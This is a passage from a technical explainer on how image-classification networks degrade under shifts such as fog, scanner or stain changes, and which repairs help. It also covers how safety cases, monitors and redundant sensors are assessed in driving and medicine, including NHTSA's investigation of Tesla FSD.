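| hair colour, no longer linked to gender (CelebA) | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | last layer |

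The early layers need retraining when the images change, and the last layer needs it when the relation between features and labels changes. Retraining any part of the network on the new images gives nearly all of the gain, and choosing the right part adds between 1 and 8 points. The experiments used 1,000 labelled images for the corrupted CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, retraining the first block helped with as few as one image per class, and its lead over full retraining shrank as the number of images grew.

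The haze example shows why the first layer is the right place to make the repair. If every pixel changes from J to 0.3J + 140, dividing the Sobel weights by 0.3 restores the sum of 400 exactly. For filters whose weights do not sum to zero, a new bias can cancel the 140. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that, in a two-layer network, some first layer can completely undo any invertible linear change of the input. Retraining only the last layer may fail, because the rectifier has already removed the hazy edge. The proof doesn't cover noise, which can't be inverted, and the rescaled weights amplify noise just as new statistics do.

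They also damaged one part of a network by adding noise to its weights. When they damaged the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for retraining the whole network and 33.7% for retraining only the last layer. When they damaged the last layer, retraining that layer gave 91.8%, while retraining only the first block gave 37.4%.

Trying every block takes one training run for each. A cheaper rule computes, for each set of weights,

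‖g‖ / ‖θ‖

where g is the gradient of the loss on the new images and θ the weights themselves. Sets with a high ratio get a higher learning rate. This took one run and came close to the best single block on corrupted images (81.4% against 82.8% on CIFAR-10).

Limiting the change to early layers also makes adaptation without labels less likely to ruin the model. Lee and colleagues used MEMO, which updates a model to lower the entropy of its average prediction over altered copies of one image, and let the updates accumulate over 2,000 images. On ImageNet-C, a small transformer's accuracy fell from 46.5% to 1.8% when all its weights were adapted, but rose to 49.0% when only the first block was. Results were again weaker on fog, where adapting the first block raised accuracy only from 55.2% to 55.8%, and adapting only the first layer within that block lowered it by almost nine points.

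### When to freeze the early layers

The common advice to freeze the early layers and retrain the late ones comes from reuse, where the classes are new but the photographs look much like the old ones. Yosinski and colleagues found almost no loss from freezing the first two layers in that situation. When a camera moves to a new climate, the classes, such as lorries, stay the same but their pixels change, so it makes more sense to retrain the early layers and freeze the late ones.

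A test on real medical images supports this, with a qualification. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from five hospitals, whose equipment and processing differ. Lee and colleagues trained a transformer on some of the hospitals, retrained parts of it with 100 labelled images from a new one, and used another 100 to choose the settings:

| part retrained | accuracy with SGD | accuracy with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
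| none | 86.2% | 96.2% |
| all | 92.3% | 96.4% |
| first (embedding) layer | 95.6% | 96.9% |
| last layer | 90.1% | 96.7% |

SGD and AdamW are two rules for updating a network's weights during training. When the original network was trained with SGD, retraining its first layer gained more than 9 points and clearly beat the alternatives. When it was trained with AdamW, it scored 96.2% before it was trained on any labelled images from the new hospital, which was higher than the SGD network scored after its best repair. The choice of which layer to retrain hardly mattered for the AdamW network.

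When retraining fails, the network is usually accurate on the few labelled images used to retrain it but less accurate on held-out ones. It can also become less accurate on the old clear-day images as it improves on foggy ones. Checking for either problem requires labelled images that were not used in the retraining.

### Augmentation and fixed front ends

The remaining remedies change how the network is built or trained, so they require a full training run, but they don't require images from the new environment.

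Augmentation is the best tested of these remedies. In the mCE table for re-estimation, DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered mCE from 76.7 to 53.6 with the old statistics, and new statistics lowered it further to 45.4, so the gains from the two remedies largely add up. Stylised training helped less. When augmentation fails, it usually improves performance on corruptions that resemble the training alterations but worsens it on others, such as fog after training with noise. An average score hides this loss.

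A second approach replaces the learned first layer with a fixed model of an animal's. VOneNet, which Dapello and colleagues introduced in 2020, puts such a front end before an ordinary CNN. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes its parts:

- A bank of Gabor filters with fixed weights. Their orientations, stripe widths and sizes are random draws from the ranges that neuroscientists measured in the primary visual cortex (V1).
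- 256 channels that behave like simple cells and 256 that behave like complex cells.
- Random noise in the responses, similar to the variability of real neurons.

Only the layers behind this front end learn. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) reports that this design makes image classification remarkably more robust to adversarial changes, which are a different threat from fog. It also reports that removing the filters for fine detail made such networks better at handling blur but more vulnerable to attacks. Some researchers have since combined several V1 models, each suited to one type of corruption.

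*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) tests front ends of this kind on a small version of ImageNet-C with 64-pixel images and argues that the benefit depends on a close match to real V1 responses. If so, not every bank of Gabor filters would provide it. In haze, a fixed Gabor filter's response still shrinks to 30%, like any other linear filter's, and the engineer can't retrain it.

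### High-pass filtering inside the network

Lee, Lee and Kwak (2025), in *Deep Edge Filter*, apply the idea of an edge filter to a network's internal responses. After one chosen layer, they subtract a local average from each feature map:

F(h) = h − average(h)

The filter subtracts a local average from each value in a feature map. With an average over three positions, it turns the row 0, 0, 200, 0, 0 into 0, −67, 133, −67, 0, and a row of equal values into zeros. This is based on the hypothesis that gradual changes across the map carry information about conditions such as lighting, and sharp changes about the object. The network has to train from scratch with the filter in place.

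The tests covered text, sound and 3D scenes as well as images. For the CNNs, accuracy on clean and severely corrupted images, with no other adaptation, was as follows:

| dataset | clean, without filter | clean, with filter | corrupted, without filter | corrupted, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 90.8% | 49.6% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.8% | 65.4% | 26.2% | 36.4% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 58.8% | 55.5% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

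The gain on CIFAR-10 is probably real, since it is about three times the standard deviation between training runs of the ordinary network. Extra computation does not explain the gain, because an ordinary convolution of the same size in the same place lowered accuracy on corrupted images to 46.9%. The filter gave practically no gain on the ImageNet classes, although it added 1.9 points when the researchers also re-estimated the statistics.

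On CIFAR-100, the Deep Edge Filter's effect depended on the corruption. It raised accuracy on pixelated images from 16.8% to 50.9%, but lowered it from 34.4% to 32.0% in fog and from 16.7% to 14.5% at low contrast. When statistics were also re-estimated, the filter lowered accuracy by 3 points in fog and 10 at low contrast, so it is a poor choice for a foggy site. The drop in fog is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because fog is mostly a gradual change. Yin and colleagues had improved accuracy in fog by removing gradual changes from the image itself, so where the filter is applied evidently matters.

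### A camera network in fog, with 200 labelled images

Suppose a company moves its roadside cameras from a dry region to a foggy one. Their CNN uses batch normalisation and sorts vehicles into a few types. The types stay the same, so this is a change in the images, and the company has 200 labelled photographs from the new sites. A sensible order of work is:

1. Divide the labelled images by camera and date, so that nearly identical frames cannot fall on both sides. Use 60 for retraining, 40 for choosing settings and 100 for the test.
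2. Test the unchanged network on the 100.
3. Collect a few hundred unlabelled images each from light and dense fog, drawn from many cameras and hours. Compute separate statistics for each, and keep the old ones for clear days.
4. Starting from the network with new statistics, retrain the first block on the 60 images. Hold the statistics fixed meanwhile, because small training batches would spoil them.
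5. Retrain all layers as a comparison, and run every version on the old clear images too.

Say the test gives these results:

| version | correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| unchanged | 58 |
| new statistics | 71 |
| new statistics, first block retrained | 78 |
| new statistics, all layers retrained | 76 |

A score of 71 out of 100 has a margin of error of about 9 points, but comparing the versions image by image is more precise. If the new statistics corrected 18 answers and made 5 wrong, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. If retraining the first block then corrected 12 and made 5 wrong, that probability would be about 14%. The scores of the last two versions differ by only two images, which is too few to show that either version is better.

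The company should install the new statistics for dense fog now. Because of the losses that Guha Majumdar and Saha found, it should use them in light fog only if they beat the old ones there. The retrained first block will probably help, which would be consistent with the results on corrupted images, but confirming a gain of 7 points would take 250 to 300 test images. Labelling those images is a better use of money than running Tent on the live stream, where long runs of similar frames could cause a collapse.

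The published gains cannot replace this test because all these experiments used simulated fog, which Agnihotri and colleagues found poorly predicts how networks rank in real fog. The company should also score near and distant vehicles separately. If the near ones recover and the distant ones don't, the fog has probably made the distant vehicles' edges fainter than the noise, and neither new statistics nor 60 images will recover them. The company should then try a new training run with many real foggy photographs, which worked for DeepLabv3+ on ACDC.

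## Deciding whether perception is reliable enough for driving and medicine

A network that sorts 78 of 100 vehicles correctly may be good enough for counting traffic. Where errors can injure people, an assessor needs a safety argument, meaning a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a perception network, the argument has four parts:

1. The operating conditions, stated precisely enough to check. "Visibility above 200 metres" or "slides from these three scanners" will do, but "normal weather" will not.
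2. Evidence that the network works in each of those conditions.
3. A way to detect that the conditions no longer hold.
4. A safe response that comes soon enough, such as slowing the car or sending the slide to a pathologist.

### What the evidence has to cover

A low average miss rate can hide a dangerous condition. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 20% in dense fog, and 1% of the pedestrians it encounters are in dense fog. Its overall miss rate is 0.3%, yet fog accounts for two thirds of the misses.

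Testing each condition separately takes a lot of data. If a detector's true miss rate is p, the chance that it finds all n pedestrians in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Detecting all 300 pedestrians in a fog test therefore supports a miss rate below 1%, while supporting a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 pedestrians. These have to be separate encounters, because a hundred frames of one pedestrian in one fog bank are closer to a single trial than to a hundred.

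The fourth part depends on time. A car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 64 metres to stop, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react adds 45. The warning must therefore come at least 109 metres before the obstacle, or 3.6 seconds at full speed. If it came one second before impact, the car would hit the obstacle before the driver started to brake.

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out how to build such a case for road vehicles. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. These can come from an insufficient specification, which leaves out something the vehicle has to handle, such as low sun on a wet road. They can also come from a performance insufficiency, where the system cannot do what its designers specified, as when a correct edge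 filter outputs 0 in haze. Faults such as a severed camera cable fall under a separate series, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, so a manufacturer has to consider drivers who stop watching the road.

ISO 21448 provides a framework and guidance, so the manufacturer has to justify its own limits for acceptable risk. ISO lists later clauses on evaluating the remaining risk, recommending whether to release the system and observing it in use.

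ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), numbered ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance for components that use AI. It describes properties of AI systems that can support a safety claim, and a 2024 ISO draft has clauses on metrics and thresholds, architecture and data. ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on machine learning in general and does not detail deep networks, so it has no test for edge filters. The first editions of both documents are still current, but ISO has marked both for revision, ISO/PAS 8800 on 10 February 2026.

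The four parts of the argument apply to hospitals, although neither document does. Hospital data show how easily the second part can fail.

### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained CNNs to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from three sources: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. One CNN trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together. The table gives its AUC, here the chance of ranking a pneumonia case above another case:

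| what ranks the X-rays | tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CNN trained on NIH and Mount Sinai | new patients from NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 |
| the same CNN | Indiana | 0.815 |
| the hospital's name alone, with no CNN | NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.861 |

The last row explains much of the first. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of all pneumonia cases in the two sets and about 20% of the other images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image puts a random pneumonia case ahead of a random other case 73% of the time. Another 25% of pairs are ties because both images come from the same hospital. Ties count as half, which brings the score to about 0.86. A network can therefore reach this score by distinguishing the hospitals, without using any information from the lungs.

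CNNs trained to identify the source of an X-ray were correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images.

Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in disease rates caused the problem by drawing smaller training sets in which only those rates varied. When pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, the CNN did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from those hospitals. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the CNN's score on new patients from the training hospitals rose, but its score in Indiana did not.

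This is strong evidence that the CNNs used a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the shortcut was texture. The image regions that influenced the CNNs included the metal markers that technicians place beside a patient to label left and right. The CNNs may also have identified the hospital from scanner noise and image processing, and Zech and colleagues could not separate all the possible causes. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because only about 1% of the 3,807 Indiana images showed pneumonia. The AUC of 0.815 on those 3,807 images has a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885.

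Naming the hospital is not enough to describe a network's operating conditions, because a hospital's own images can also change. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested their network on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution, collected over overlapping periods of the COVID-19 pandemic. It detected COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.76 on the first set, which had 9,860 patients, and 0.67 on the second, which had 5,893.

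### Stain and scanner on tissue slides

A network that reads tissue slides can use a low-level feature, such as colour, as a proxy for disease. Pathologists stain tissue so that cell nuclei turn purple, and tumours often have more densely packed nuclei. Suppose a network measures the average amount of purple. At the first hospital, healthy tissue scores 40 and tumours score 60, so training puts the threshold at 50. A second hospital uses a darker stain, which adds 20 to every score. Healthy tissue now scores 60, so the network labels every slide as a tumour, even though its colour filter measures purple as accurately as before.

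The Camelyon17 slides, which Lee and colleagues used to test retraining, allow a measurement of the loss at an unseen hospital. For *WILDS* (2021), a collection of tests under real distribution shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues cut the slides into patches of 96 × 96 pixels. The network has to tell whether the central part of each patch contains tumour tissue. They trained DenseNet-121 from scratch on patches from three of the five hospitals:

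| test images | accuracy |
|---|---|
| the three training hospitals | 93.2% |
| a fourth hospital, used to choose settings | 84.9% |
| a fifth hospital, used only for the test | 70.3% |

Tumour and healthy patches were about equally common, so disease rates cannot explain this drop, although they did explain the one for the X-rays. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital because its slides looked the most distinctive, so 70.3% is closer to a bad case than a typical one. The result also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The more accurate of Lee and colleagues' two transformers avoided a loss this large.

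The features of larger models still reflect which hospital an image came from. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models Are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten large networks pretrained on tissue images. For each image, they found the images with the most similar features, then divided the number with the same tissue type from a different hospital by the number with a different tissue type from the same hospital. A ratio above 1 means that tissue type influences the features more than the hospital does. Only one of the ten models exceeded 1, and only slightly. When classifiers built on these features misidentified a cancer type, they tended to confuse it with other types from the same hospital.

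An assessor can test whether diagnoses depend on a hospital signature by restaining or rescanning the same tissue, or by digitally changing only the image's colours, and counting how many diagnoses change. The presence of the signature alone does not prove that a given diagnosis depends on it.

### The investigation of Tesla's driver assistance

Driving conditions can change within seconds. On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which the car killed a pedestrian.

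On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles, as Sriram and Shepardson reported for Reuters. By then it had identified nine crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) focuses on FSD's "degradation detection", which is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this function either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

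The alleged defect is therefore a failure of the third and fourth parts of the safety argument. NHTSA is asking whether the system detects when its cameras cannot see through fog, and whether it warns the driver in time.

Tesla began work on an update to this function on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency planned to examine six more recent incidents. It also suspected under-reporting, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged.

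In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, the agency put 24 requests to Tesla. Several follow the structure of a safety argument closely:

- the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare
- the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or dust
- the thresholds of the functions that detect poor visibility, with counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms
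- the time from the first appearance of the obscuring condition to its detection, and from there to the alert and to disengagement
- the reasons for a 2024 change that turned one alert from red to yellow and removed its chime

In the letter, NHTSA also questioned how Tesla describes the conditions in which its system can operate. One example was a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, stating that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asked whether this matches the system's design and its performance in tests. Tesla could not support such a broad description with evidence, because the number of possible conditions is unlimited.

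Tesla had to answer by 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about individual crashes and software changes. As of 6 August, the date of the memo, the case was still an engineering analysis, and NHTSA had neither concluded that a defect existed nor sought a recall.

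The records of these crashes do not show that edge filters failed in fog. If a car fails to react to a vehicle ahead, the cause may be glare that saturated the sensor, weak responses in the early layers, a classifier error despite good features, tracking software that dropped the object, or a planner that did not respond to it. The phrase "never detected" could describe several of these failures. To identify the cause, an engineer would have to run the original camera recording through the same software version and compare the responses at every stage with those from a clear day.

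Outsiders rarely have that material. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and Tesla redacted the reasons from the reports. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) again questioned what the public can learn from redacted federal records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. "Engaged" means only that the system was on, which does not establish that the system caused the crash or which layer of a network was responsible.

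### Detecting unfamiliar input from feature statistics

One way to detect a departure from the stated conditions is to monitor the Gram matrix of early feature maps. A monitor can store the normal range of each entry and measure how far a new image's entries fall outside it. For example, haze that reduces every response to 30% of its original value reduces every entry to 9%, because the entries are computed from products of two responses.

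Sastry and Oore (2020) built a detector of this kind in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices*. For each class, they recorded the lowest and highest value of every entry over the training images. The deviation of a new value g is

- (min − g)/|min| if g is below the range,
- (g − max)/|max| if g is above it,
- 0 otherwise.

If an entry normally lies between 6 and 10, and haze reduces it from a typical 8 to 0.72, the deviation is (6 − 0.72)/6 = 0.88. The detector adds the deviations over many entries and layers and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

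Sastry and Oore set their detector's threshold so that 5% of familiar images caused a false alarm. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the detector flagged about 98% of photographed house numbers, but only about a third of the images from CIFAR-100, which show other kinds of objects in similar small photographs. When they trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, it flagged about 12%, not much above the false-alarm rate. The detector used layers from the whole network, so these figures do not show what the early layers could do alone. They are consistent with what the early layers measure, because an unfamiliar animal in ordinary light has ordinary edges and textures.

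Such a monitor can also miss failures that affect only small objects. If a pedestrian occupies 0.5% of the image and glare erases every edge there, an average over the whole feature map changes by about 0.5%, far less than it varies from one street to the next. Computing the statistics separately for each region would help but would also cause more false alarms, because statistics from a small region vary more.

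Even a 5% false-alarm rate is a serious problem in use, because at 30 frames per second it means 1.5 false alarms every second on average. Suppose dense fog is present in 1% of frames and the monitor detects 98% of them. Out of 10,000 frames, it raises 98 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is correct. Engineers can require the signal to persist for a second or two, which removes brief false alarms but delays the warning, and there was little time to spare in the braking example. In its letter, NHTSA asks about the same trade-off, specifically whether changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility also caused more misses.

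An alarm also does not show how much accuracy the network has lost. Schneider and colleagues could predict that loss closely only for types of corruption they had already measured. If the network re-estimates its normalisation statistics while in use, the monitor has to read the responses before the network rescales them, because rescaling would hide the effect of haze that the monitor is meant to detect.

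### Whether a second network helps

A common safeguard is to add a second detector and brake if either one detects a pedestrian. If each misses 1% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. If they miss the same pedestrians, together they still miss 1%, the same as one detector alone.

Researchers measure where a pair lies between these extremes with error consistency:

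κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of images on which both networks are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. For two detectors with the same miss rate p, the formula can be rearranged to give the share that both miss:

q = p² + κ · p(1 − p)

| κ | missed by both, at p = 1% | missed pedestrians per million |
|---|---|---|
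| 0 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1,090 |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 5,050 |
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 |

Even a consistency of 0.1 makes joint misses eleven times as common as independence would suggest.

Separately trained CNNs share many errors. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) measured error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* and found that it was high between CNNs with quite different architectures, but only slightly above chance between CNNs and people.

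Edge and colour filters recur in many networks, and these shared early features can cause shared errors. If two networks both lose a faint edge in the first layer, neither can recover it later. But two networks can also make the same errors without sharing any features. Suppose two detectors each miss 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 20% in dense fog, and fog affects 1% of pedestrians. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each kind of weather. If we multiplied their overall miss rates, we would expect both to miss 0.0009% of pedestrians. They would actually both miss 0.04%, about 45 times as many, because fog makes the same pedestrians hard for both to detect.

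Image difficulty accounts for a large share of the agreement between networks in ordinary tests. In *Trivial or Impossible* (2021), Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues compared many networks on ImageNet and found that every network got the same 46.0% of the validation images right and the same 11.5% wrong, so only the remaining 42.5% could show differences between them.

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) found in *No One Representation to Rule Them All* that the more networks' training methods differed, the less similar their errors were. Training on different data had an especially large effect, while changing only the random starting weights made little difference. A second copy of the same CNN trained on the same images should therefore add little protection.

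None of these studies isolated the early layers. Doing so would require two groups of network pairs with the same later layers and training images. In one group, the two networks in each pair would share a frozen first block, and in the other, each network would learn its own. If consistency in real fog were clearly higher in the first group, we could attribute part of the shared failures to the early features. Without that experiment, the evidence supports the warning that similar networks fail together but doesn't show that their edge filters are the reason.

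### Radar, lidar and human readers

A different type of sensor is a better safeguard than a second network on the same camera, because the conditions that degrade the camera's images may not affect the other sensor. Automotive radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so fog hardly weakens them. Lidar measures distance with its own laser pulses, which makes it useful at night, but their wavelength is close to that of visible light, so fog scatters them too. In fog, radar is therefore less likely than lidar to fail at the same time as the camera.

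Radar locates objects less precisely than a camera, a person reflects much less of its signal than a car does, and bridges and signs produce strong echoes. Designers often filter out echoes from stationary objects to avoid false braking, but this can also remove the echo from a stopped vehicle. Some failures affect every sensor, such as when a parked van hides a child, and others occur in the software that combines their data.

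The rule for combining the sensors' reports matters as much as the hardware. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it rarely misses one, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both report one, falsealarms become rare, but two sensors that each independently miss 1% of obstacles together miss 1.99%, more than either alone. A network that learns from clear-weather data how to combine the sensors may rely almost entirely on the camera, because the camera is usually right in clear weather.

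Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA has asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Showing that would require the recorded or reconstructed radar response to each scene.

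In a hospital, the different sensor may be a pathologist. People and CNNs made largely different errors in the tests by Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, so a pathologist should catch more of a network's mistakes than a second CNN would. Those tests used everyday objects, so a hospital would need to check how often its pathologists and its network make the same errors on its own slides. The pathologist should also record a diagnosis before seeing the network's, or the two diagnoses will no longer be independent.

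### Evidence an assessor should ask for

| evidence | failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| operating conditions with measurable limits, such as minimum visibility or approved scanners and stains | a condition that nobody specified |
| misses in each condition, with the number of separate encounters or patients | a good average that hides failures in fog or at night |
| results at a site or with a camera left out of training, with weights and thresholds fixed | reliance on a hospital's or camera's signature |
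| disease rates by hospital, and diagnoses for the same tissue after restaining or rescanning | scanner or stain texture standing in for disease |
| detections and false alarms of the monitor, including for unfamiliar objects in clear light | a monitor that recognises fog but not new objects, or one that drivers learn to ignore |
| times from the onset of poor visibility to the alert and to a safe state | a warning that comes too late |
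| joint misses of the main and backup systems on the same scenes, in the worst permitted conditions | a backup that fails together with the main system |
| raw recordings, software versions and responses at each stage for every incident | a repair aimed at the wrong part of the system |
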